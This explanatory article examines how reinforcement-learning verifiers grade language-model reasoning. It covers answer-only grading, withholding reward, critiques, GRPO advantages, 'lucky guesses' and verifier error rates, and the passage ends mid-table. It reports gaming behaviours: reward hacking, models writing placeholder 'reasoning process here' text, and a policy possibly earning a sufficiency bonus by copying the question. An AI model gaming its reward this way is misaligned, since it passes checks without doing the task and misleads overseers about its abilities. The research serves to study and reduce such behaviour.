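# Should verifiers in reinforcement learning send flawed reasoning back or grade only the final output?

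## What a verifier does during training, and the three choices it has

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. When a language model solves a problem, its action is writing the solution, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The score is usually for the finished solution. The verifier is the component that judges the solution. It may be a few lines of code that compare two numbers, or a second language model that reads the whole solution and comments on it. Designers differ on what the verifier should do when a solution goes wrong partway through. The awkward case is when such a solution still reaches the right answer.

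One turn of the training loop looks like this:

1. The training program poses a problem, say: find the area of a circle of radius 2.
2. The *policy*, which is the model under training, writes an *attempt*: one complete solution, with its reasoning and its final answer.
3. The verifier returns a verdict on the attempt.
4. A fixed rule turns the verdict into a reward, often just 1 or 0.
5. An update shifts the policy's weights, so that the tokens of well-rewarded attempts become more probable and those of poorly rewarded attempts less so.

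An *episode* begins when the model receives a problem and ends when it receives the reward. In the simplest setup, an episode contains one attempt. If the verifier can trigger another attempt, it may contain several.

When the reward comes from an automatic check, the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the method under that name. It replaced the reward model, a network that earlier systems had used to score outputs, with a checking function. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives answer comparison, unit tests for code and theorem provers as examples of such checks. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing RLVR because every problem in the training set had an unambiguous programmatic check. This avoided the need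 for a reward model, whose noise might have dominated the learning. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), RLVR is now the standard method for post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text.

### From reward to update

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy problem nearly every attempt earns it, and on a hard one it is a rare event that the update ought to make the most of. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, deals with this by comparison. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper relative of an older algorithm, PPO, which needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. The policy writes a group of G attempts at the same problem, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. Attempt number *i*, with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, then gets an *advantage*:

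$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To prevent abrupt changes to the policy, a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by moving a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 attempts per problem, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI's account of its reasoning models, used 16.

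When the reward comes only at the end of an attempt, every token in that attempt receives the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces or discourages a good line of algebra along with a blunder two lines below it.

If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every numerator in the formula is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem, whether the attempts were all right or all wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also inflates advantages on problems where nearly all the attempts succeed or nearly all fail. In a group of eight attempts, a right answer gets +1.00 if four are right, but +2.65 if it is the only right one.

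### Right answers, sound reasoning, and the gap between them

An answer can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or flawed. That makes four cases, and the circle is enough to show them all:

| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | πr² = π × 2² = 4π | 2πr = 2π × 2 = 4π |
| **Wrong answer** | works out 4π correctly, then enters 4 as the final answer | puts the diameter into πr² and gets 16π |

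The top right cell is the problematic case. The formula 2πr gives a circle's circumference, not its area, but the two happen to be the same number at radius 2. At radius 3, the formula gives 6π, while the area is 9π. A policy rewarded for using 2πr on this problem is therefore being trained to use a method that fails at other radii. *PRIME*, a benchmark for verifiers by Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), gives this example and calls a right answer reached through flawed reasoning a *lucky guess*.

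They also show how three kinds of verifier judge a version of the attempt that ends with "4pi" in plain letters. A rule-based checker rejects it because it cannot match "4pi" to "4π". A model that looks only at the final answer accepts it. A model that also reads the derivation detects the wrong formula, and marks the answer right but the solution as a whole wrong. The rule-based checker also reached the right overall verdict, but only because it failed to match the notation.

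*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sampled about 1,000 attempts from an 8-billion-parameter model and had every step judged separately. Of these, 194 had a right answer and no wrong step, 194 had a right answer and at least one wrong step, 18 had a wrong answer and no wrong step, and 591 had a wrong answer and at least one wrong step. An answer check and a reasoning check would therefore disagree on 212 attempts, and in 194 of those the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. Counting all 194 as lucky guesses is probably too generous, since an attempt falls in this group even if the model corrected its mistake a line later.

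The distinction predates RLVR. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared a model that learned from final answers alone with one that imitated human worked solutions. The two models gave wrong answers at similar rates (16.6% and 14.8%), but 12.4% of the first model's right answers came with a reasoning error, against 4.4% of the second's. On harder problems, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found that a reward model trained on step-by-step labels picks correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final-answer labels. It used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and did not train the solver by reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show what a verifier should do during training.

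### The three choices

*Answer-only grading* bases the reward on the final answer and then ends the episode, so the circumference attempt gets the full reward of 1. *DeepSeek-R1* is the standard example. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from a check of the final answer plus a small requirement that the reasoning appear between designated tags, "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". DeepSeek-AI chose this design because its researchers suspected that human-defined patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, and because they had seen learned reward models lead to *reward hacking*, in which a policy gets high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

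*Withholding reward* also ends the episode after one attempt, but the verifier reads the reasoning and gives less reward, or none, if it finds a flaw. Wang and colleagues multiply two yes-or-no judgments, one on the answer and one on the derivation, so an attempt earns 1 only if it passes both. The circumference attempt earns 0, and the policy gets no explanation to distinguish that 0 from the one for 16π.

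*Sending back* an attempt continues the episode. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), the verifier reads an attempt and returns "accept" or "reject" with a *critique*, a written explanation of what is wrong. After a rejection, the policy receives the problem, its last attempt and the critique, and writes a new attempt. The loop stops at the first acceptance or after a fixed number of rounds. In the circle example, a useful critique would be that 2πr measures the distance around the edge, and the policy would start again from πr².

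These labels combine three things that a designer can set separately: what the verifier reads, what it does about a flaw, and what the reward depends on. A verifier can read every step even when the reward depends mostly on the final answer. In *Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system for problems with images, the verifier reads each reasoning step as the policy writes it and gives feedback before the next step. The reward is 0.8 for the right answer, 0.1 for correct formatting, and at most 0.1 for the share of steps that the verifier did not flag. A correctly formatted right answer would therefore earn 0.9 even if the verifier flagged every step, compared with 1.0 if it flagged none.

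| Design | The verifier reads | On finding a flaw | The reward depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (Zero model) | the final answer and the format | pays less and ends the episode | answer and format |
| Wang and colleagues | answer and reasoning | pays nothing and ends the episode | answer and reasoning together |
| Wu and Raghunathan | the whole attempt | sends it back with a critique | the last answer only |
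| Sun and colleagues | each step as it appears | guides the next step | mostly the answer, slightly the flagged steps |

That last tenth can matter more than its size suggests. If every attempt in a group gets the answer and the format right, their rewards differ only because of the flagged steps. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so that small difference affects training as much as a large one would.

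### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the policy writes eight attempts at the circle problem. Two use πr² and get 4π, one uses 2πr and also gets 4π, and the other five get different answers.

Answer-only grading gives three attempts a reward of 1 and five a reward of 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29. Training therefore reinforces the lucky guess as strongly as the two sound solutions. If the verifier withholds the reward for the lucky guess, only two attempts receive 1, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433, and the lucky guess's advantage becomes −0.58.

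| Attempts | Answer-only grading | Reward withheld from the lucky guess |
|---|---|---|
| Two sound solutions, 4π | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| Lucky guess, 4π | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Five wrong answers | −0.77 | −0.58 |

(These figures use the population standard deviation, as Xie and colleagues do. The result depends somewhat on that convention, a point that *OR Else* (2026) makes about GRPO in general. With the sample version, the lucky guess goes from +1.21 to −0.54.)

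Changing one verdict changes all eight numbers. The sound solutions gain because success is now rarer in the group, and the five wrong answers receive a smaller penalty because the group's average has dropped.

Lowering the lucky guess's reward may not be enough to discourage it. At half reward, its advantage is still about +0.44, because 0.5 is well above the group's average. With these eight attempts, the advantage becomes negative only when the reward is below about 0.29. A designer who deducts a few tenths for bad reasoning may therefore still reinforce it, only more slowly.

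The two designs differ most when the lucky guess is the only right answer in the group. Answer-only grading then gives it an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible for a group of eight with 0-or-1 rewards. If the verifier withholds the reward instead, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

All of this assumes that the verifier judges the reasoning correctly. It can pass flawed reasoning, which is a *missed flaw*, or reject sound reasoning, which is a *false rejection*. If it misses the flaw in the 2πr attempt, the values return to those in the answer-only column. A false rejection introduces a new error. If the verifier catches the lucky guess but also rejects one of the two sound solutions, that solution drops from +1.73 to −0.38, and training pushes the policy away from the correct formula.

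The effect of sending an attempt back on these numbers depends heavily on which attempt it is. Suppose the reward depends on the last answer, as it does for Wu and Raghunathan, and the verifier returns one of the five wrong attempts. If the policy repairs it, the episode's reward rises from 0 to 1, and four of the eight episodes now succeed, with an advantage of +1.00 each.

Suppose the verifier instead returns only the lucky guess. The policy replaces 2πr with πr² and arrives at 4π again. The reward is 1 and the advantage is +1.29, the same as without the revision, but the reward now partly reinforces a sound derivation. It also partly reinforces the flawed first attempt, unless the training program separates the two. The revision cannot raise the reward, but it can lower it if the policy abandons a right answer. An answer-based reward therefore gives the policy no incentive to act on such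 a critique. In Wu and Raghunathan's system, part of the verifier's own training even discourages sending lucky guesses back, since it rewards the verifier for accepting attempts with right answers and rejecting the rest.

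## What grading only the final answer rewards

Answer-only grading reinforces the lucky guess in the circle problem, but that is one update on one problem. A training run makes thousands of updates, and 2πr gives the wrong answer at other radii, so training might eliminate the method without anyone reading the reasoning. Training might also entrench the method. Researchers have found evidence for both outcomes, partly because they have measured different things.

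### Six kinds of lucky guess

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines what a model writes after answer-only training. The researchers took a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family and trained it that way. They then collected 680 attempts, four at each of 170 mathematics problems. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted a list of the ways in which flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Four people with training in advanced mathematics went through the attempts by hand, and the researchers revised the list to fit what they found. It has six kinds:

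| Kind | Example | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | divides by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | tests n = 1, 2, 3 and declares a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | confused working, then the right value with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | assumes a triangle is equilateral, which the largest one happens to be | 18 |
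| Irrelevant errors | finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these errors are worse than others. Dividing by x without checking that it isn't zero leaves a gap in the write-up, but the method will usually work on the next problem too. Cancelling matching digits, as with the sixes, gives the wrong answer for almost every other fraction.

In another attempt from the study, the model reached the right answer through a coincidence that is hard to spot. The problem describes a move with three steps: reflect a point in the x-axis, shift it up by 2, then reflect it in the y-axis. After six moves the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model undid six single steps instead of six whole moves, so it reversed only two moves. It still got the correct answer, (−7, −1), because two moves bring any point back to where it was. With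 five moves, the same method would give (−7, 1), but the right answer would be (7, 3).

The researchers suspected that miracle steps come from memorization. A model that had seen a problem and its answer in earlier training might recall the answer without being able to derive it. To test this, they had the model answer without any reasoning and collected its most likely answers, up to 64 per problem. The right answer was among them for 83% of the miracle steps, compared with 63% of the other lucky guesses. They call this a correlation, but it is fairly weak. With only 21 miracle steps in the tally, the 20-point gap amounts to about four attempts. The right answer may also appear among 64 candidates because it is easy to guess, not because the model memorized it.

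In the researchers' comparison of human labels with an automatic judge's, the humans marked 152 of this model's 403 right answers (38%) as lucky guesses. The tally by kind adds up to only 131, which would be 33%. The count covers the model only after training, so we can't tell from it whether training created these habits or just failed to remove them.

### How common they are in other models

The same researchers gave four commercial models from 2025 one try at each of 32 problems. Lucky guesses made up 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers (14%), 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (30%), 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 (42%) and 12 of 25 for o4-mini (48%).

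These rates are high because the researchers kept only problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. Every problem in the set can therefore be answered correctly through flawed reasoning, and problems where sound reasoning comes easily are missing. The rates would very likely be lower on an ordinary set. o4-mini also often left out steps, which made its attempts hard to judge and may have raised its count.

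One of the 32 problems asks how many pairs of positive numbers (a, b) satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The answer is 1. A proof has to show that the left side is never smaller than the right, and that the two are equal only at a = 1/2 and b = 1. Claude found that pair by trial, reported some other values that didn't work, and declared the pair unique.

Studies without this selection report lower figures for strong models. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models looked for defects in attempts at the 2026 AIME, an American high-school math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Nemotron-3-super, the model tested, got 80% of the answers right. Its attempts with wrong answers averaged 2.31 fatal defects, while those with right answers averaged 0.17, so at most 17% of the attempts with right answers can have contained a fatal defect.

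A right answer may not be a lucky guess even when the reasoning contains an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts 24 attempts that reached the right answer but contained a reasoning error. In eight of them, the error was in a side exploration or the model fixed it before concluding. Another seven errors concerned supplementary claims, and seven were slips that could not change the conclusion. Only two attempts lacked a valid argument for their answer.

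Weaker or older models do worse. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model as judge and found that 20% to 40% of the right answers from three open models were lucky guesses before any further reinforcement learning. These numbers probably depend as much on how strictly a study defines a flaw as on the choice of model.

### The argument that training repairs reasoning by itself

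Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make the opposing case. They start from a modest assumption: an attempt with sound reasoning is likelier to end in the right answer than an attempt with flawed reasoning. Call the two probabilities α and β, so that α > β, and let p be the share of the policy's attempts at a problem that reason soundly. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the average reward is

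$$\mu = p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta$$

Sound attempts earn α on average and flawed ones earn β. Subtracting μ from each and dividing by the standard deviation σ, as GRPO does, gives the expected advantages:

$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Since α is larger than β, the first is positive and the second negative. On average, each update makes sound reasoning more likely, even though the reward never depends on the reasoning. The proof also assumes that the group is large enough for stable averages and contains both right and wrong answers.

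The circle problem shows how this can be true even though the lucky guess is still rewarded. Two of the eight attempts are sound and both succeed, so p = 0.25 and α = 1. If the other six all have flawed reasoning, one of them succeeds, so β = 1/6. The formulas then give average advantages of +1.29 for sound reasoning and −0.43 for flawed reasoning. The lucky guess still has an advantage of +1.29, but the five flawed attempts that failed bring the average for flawed reasoning down to −0.43.

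Wen and colleagues also expect α to rise and β to fall during training, which would widen the gap and speed up the improvement. The theorem does not prove that α and β will change this way.

### Counting only right answers with sound reasoning

The theorem concerns the training problems. For evidence on new problems, Wen and colleagues turned to a dispute about *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts gives the right answer. Earlier work had found that RLVR raises pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, but that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) often matches or beats the trained model when k is large. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only increases the frequency of solutions the base model could already find.

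Wen and colleagues suspected that the base model's successes at large k were often lucky guesses. They defined a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If G attempts include C right answers, and D of those have sound reasoning, then

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

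For the circle problem, with G = 8, C = 3 and D = 2, pass@4 is 0.93 and CoT-Pass@4 is 0.79.

On ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with a version trained with RLVR, as in the earlier work. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, up to K = 1024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was much less apparent on the easier benchmarks Math-500 and AMC23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

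In a problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, the base model treated the rhombus as a square, which nothing in the problem implies, and got the right answer, 480, by luck. In another problem, it used a wrong volume formula, wrote that it had calculated the values, and gave the correct answer, 104. Miracle steps evidently occur before any answer-only training.

The judge in these comparisons was an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It checked each attempt three times, and the researchers reported results for attempts that passed at least one check, a majority, or all three. If the checks were independent, a judge that missed a flaw 20% of the time would miss it all three times in only 0.8% of cases. But three runs of one model probably tend to miss the same flaws, so repeating the check helps less than that figure suggests. The researchers verified some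 of the hardest cases by hand. The judge was also instructed to count missing steps as errors, so part of the trained model's lead may come from fuller write-ups.

Wen and colleagues then repeated the training themselves and judged the model's attempts along the way. The share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first steps onward, on both easy and hard training problems. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those attempts contained flawed reasoning.

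### When flawed reasoning pays

The theorem treats flawed reasoning as a single category, but the same arithmetic applies to any particular habit. If a habit leads to the right answer with probability *b*, its expected advantage is (*b* − μ)/σ. Training therefore reinforces a flawed habit whenever the habit succeeds more often than the policy's average on that problem.

On a question with four options, a blind guess succeeds 25% of the time. If the policy's average success rate is only 10%, guessing does better than average, so the updates reinforce it. Once the average rises above 25%, the updates start to discourage guessing. This fits Ding and colleagues' observation that lucky guesses are most common on problems the policy rarely gets right and become rarer as its accuracy on a problem increases.

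On questions that stay too hard for the model, its average score stays low. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, found that when a model could not beat random guessing on a question, it rarely produced an attempt with sound reasoning. GRPO reinforces a right answer most strongly when it is the only one in its group, but on such questions that answer is probably a guess.

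They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, using a GRPO variant and answer-only rewards. They measured accuracy and the share of right answers with sound reasoning, before and after:

| Test set | Accuracy | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (the training set's own test) | 41.9% → 58.9% | 47.0% → 63.7% |
| GSM8K | 55.6% → 77.4% | 66.0% → 71.2% |
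| MATH | 45.1% → 62.5% | 45.7% → 46.3% |

On AQuA this looks like the repair that Wen and colleagues describe. On MATH, multiplying the columns suggests that sound solutions rose from roughly 21% to 29% of all attempts, while lucky guesses rose from roughly 24% to 34%. Answer-only training can evidently make sound reasoning more common while also making flawed reasoning reach the right answer more often.

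Ding and colleagues saw something similar in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy rose steadily during answer-only training, but lucky guesses remained at about 30% of its right answers. For that share to stay constant while sound reasoning becomes more common, flawed reasoning must be getting better at reaching right answers. In the theorem's terms, β is rising relative to α, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues expect. Both groups trained on the same collection of problems, but they used different judges and models of different size and specialization, so it is hard to say why only one saw the share of sound reasoning among right answers rise.

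The mix of problems may partly explain this. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) separates problems that a model learns during training from those it fails to learn even though it sometimes answers them correctly. Among correct answers, reasoning quality improved substantially on the first group but stayed low on many problems in the second. Training on only the easy and learnable problems did not help.

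Memorized answers undermine the theorem differently. If a policy can recall the answer regardless of its reasoning, α and β are almost equal, both expected advantages shrink towards zero, and training does almost nothing to improve the reasoning. If long derivations also make the policy more likely to misstate its final answer, β can exceed α, and training then favors flawed reasoning over correct reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that biases from pretraining could coincide with right answers and be reinforced.

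The Qwen2.5 models, which several of these studies use, are a particular concern. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that researchers had improved these models' mathematics scores with very few labeled examples, with none, and even with random rewards, but that the same methods failed on Llama and OLMo models. A random reward carries no information about the answer, so it can't be teaching sound reasoning.

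At the other extreme, some tasks have no shortcut. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a small, simplified network that must follow a path through a graph, a task it cannot solve without writing intermediate steps. The paper proves that answer-only training leads the network to a correct step-by-step method, but learning becomes infeasible if the training set has too few short, easy examples.

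### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Reasoning can also have no effect on the answer, if the model would have given the same answer without it. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an extreme example from problems with images, in which the reasoning arrives at −11 but the final answer is 10, which earns the reward. In the paper's 7-billion-parameter model, answer-only training raised average accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%. The share of answers that were both right and consistent with their reasoning rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%, so nearly all of the gain consisted of right answers that the reasoning did not support.

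Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, developed two metrics for this problem. *Causal Importance of Reasoning*, or CIR, measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability *p<sub>k</sub>* that it gives to its eventual answer. They compare this with *p<sub>T</sub>*, the probability after all T tokens, and average over every cut:

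$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Bernoulli(*p*) is a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the answer's probability is 0.9 before the reasoning starts and stays there throughout, CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last line and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.53 with base-2 logarithms.

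*Sufficiency of Reasoning*, or SR, measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning *t*, which leaves *t′*. A second model then predicts the answer twice, once with the question *q* and once without it:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(q, t') = \hat{y}(t')\big]$$

Here *ŷ* is the predicted answer, and SR is 1 when the two predictions agree and 0 when they differ.

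Neither metric measures whether the reasoning is correct. The circumference attempt would probably score well on both, since its answer comes from the calculation and a reader can follow the calculation to 4π.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises such as rotating a matrix, sorting words and solving small sudokus. CIR fell during training on 19 tasks, and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means cutting the reasoning short made almost no difference to the answer. By the end of its training on one logic puzzle, a Llama model of the same size was writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions, instead of reasoning.

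This is probably because the models didn't need to reason on these tasks. To check, the researchers trained the model again with instructions to answer directly. On tasks where both metrics had ended below 0.15, direct answering did about as well as reasoning, and on average 5 percentage points better. On tasks where either metric had ended high, reasoning did 18 percentage points better. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) reports a related result for models that score image quality, where answer-based training produced more useful reasoning but the models depended on it less.

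The exception was tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, in which CIR and SR reliably improved. Below that threshold, SR fell in 63% of the tasks. The threshold is approximate. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 0.11 to 0.56, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Results also varied with model size. Most tasks ended with low scores in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whereas SR generally improved in a 7-billion-parameter one.

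### What the three main studies have in common

The results of *Miracle Steps*, Wen and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues are compatible, although they seem to conflict. *Miracle Steps* found many lucky guesses in a 4-billion-parameter model after training, but did not measure whether they had become more or less common. Wen and colleagues found that sound reasoning became more common in a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, although lucky guesses persisted. Yu and colleagues found that smaller models often stopped relying on their reasoning on puzzles they could answer directly.

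Together, these findings suggest that answer-only grading improves reasoning to the extent that the reasoning produces the right answers. This is nearly the case for hard competition problems with unguessable answers, but not for many short puzzles. This dependence would also explain why Yu and colleagues saw both metrics improve on difficult mathematics with a model whose reasoning got worse elsewhere.

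The evidence is narrow because these three studies trained only models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, nearly all of them Qwen models. Larger models might start with sounder reasoning to reinforce, or they might recall more answers from memory, and the theorem allows for either possibility.

### Two ways to keep the reasoning relevant

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies that keep the answer check. The first adds a little supervised training before reinforcement learning. They picked eight tasks where both metrics had ended near zero, collected step-by-step solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, and trained the policy to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. They then ran the usual reinforcement learning, which grades only the final answer.

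| Solutions imitated beforehand | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose from about 0.3 without imitation to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets. Even two or eight examples helped, which suggests that the model could reason usefully on these tasks but answer-only training had given it no incentive to do so.

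The second remedy adds one of the metrics to the reward, with a weight *w*:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + w \cdot \mathrm{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + w \cdot \mathrm{CIR}$$

The researchers measured CIR at only ten cuts per attempt to save computation. With *w* = 1, rewarding either metric generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with answer-only rewards. Because a policy could in principle earn the SR bonus by copying the question into its reasoning, the researchers recalculated SR after removing paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. The bonus did not reliably help on tasks where the model's accuracy started near zero, since it carries no information about how to solve them.

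A later method, *CRoS* (2026), computes a reward for causal importance on scrambled reasoning. One of its tests measures how often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint planted in the question. The rate was 34.0% for models trained with this reward and 20.2% for the strongest alternative. The lead was much smaller, 43.4% to 41.4%, on a score based on CoT-Pass@K, which does require sound reasoning.

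## Checking the reasoning and withholding the reward when it is flawed

The case for withholding reward for flawed reasoning, rather than grading only the final answer, depends first on how reliably a verifier can tell flawed reasoning from sound when both lead to the right answer.

### How well verifiers find flaws

Wang and colleagues built PRIME to measure this. In a preliminary sample of model solutions to science and engineering problems, human annotators marked 16.98% as lucky guesses. The finished benchmark has about 2,530 attempts at college-level problems, and 18 experts labeled both the answer and the reasoning of each. Verifiers caught fewer than half of the lucky guesses in it:

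| Verifier | Lucky guesses caught |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.92% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.14% |
| Four specialized answer verifiers | 4.66% to 11.89% |

The specialized verifiers do badly because their developers designed them mainly to match final answers, not to follow derivations.

The 45.92% was measured on cases chosen to be hard. Wang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judge every attempt eight times, and they kept only the attempts on which its verdicts split. This removed the lucky guesses that the model always catches and those it always misses, so the filter by itself would produce a catch rate of roughly half. The model's rate on ordinary lucky guesses could be higher or lower. The list also leaves out the strongest commercial models. On the whole benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts' overall verdict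 88.56% of the time, compared with 81.64% for GPT-OSS-120B.

A human check of Gemini in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* had no such filter. It covers 859 attempts with right answers:

| Human verdict | Gemini accepts | Gemini flags a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning (555) | 462 | 93 |
| Flawed reasoning (304) | 9 | 295 |

Gemini missed 9 of 304 flaws (3%) but falsely rejected 93 of 555 sound attempts (17%). Of its 388 accusations, 93 (24%) were spurious, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion that it makes "very few spurious accusations". Their 98.1% precision figure covers the attempts that Gemini accepted, not the ones it flagged.

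The verifiers' prompts probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. PRIME's verifier must presume the reasoning is correct unless it finds a fundamental error, and must pass an attempt that shows no working. The verifier in the *Miracle Steps* study must look for errors, logical flaws and "imprecise points". A designer can therefore reword the prompt so that the verifier misses fewer flaws or rejects fewer sound attempts, but it is hard to achieve both. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), verifiers given prompts tuned to detect errors wrongly flagged up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

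Models also differ in strictness on the same task. On the proof-checking test in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 made 95 false rejections and missed 112 flaws, while a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, made only 17 false rejections but missed 251 flaws. All but one of GPT-5.5's false rejections came from excessive strictness. Of the flaws it missed, the largest group was unjustified logical leaps (51), compared with 15 computational errors.

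GPT-OSS-120B has the same weakness. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) manually reviewed 17 solutions that GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4 had graded differently, and found that GPT-OSS-120B had accepted ten that left out an important step. This matters for lucky guesses, because a model that recalls an answer without deriving it will typically leave out such a step.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, nine frontier models judging together amount to only about two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The synthesis also describes a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted 2.0% of deliberately corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

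Locating a flaw is harder still. *Process reward models* are trained to score each step of a solution. *Reasoning Jury* notes that the strongest ones reach a balanced F1 of only 0.35 to 0.60 on Hard2Verify, a benchmark of open-ended problems with human labels for every step. A score of 1 would require identifying all the correct steps and all the incorrect ones.

### Paying only when the answer and the reasoning both pass

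Imperfect verifiers can still improve training. Wang and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, for 300 steps with 16 attempts per problem. In one version GPT-OSS-120B checked only the final answer. In the other it also checked the reasoning, and an attempt earned 1 only if both were right. They then repeated the second version with weaker verifiers. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

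| Verifier during training | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.13 | 24.79 |
| Rule-based answer check | 35.04 | 39.07 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, answer only | 37.12 | 43.15 |
| Qwen3-4B, answer and reasoning | 34.40 | 42.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer and reasoning | 37.16 | 42.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, answer and reasoning | 41.26 | 44.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, answer and reasoning | 41.70 | 47.07 |

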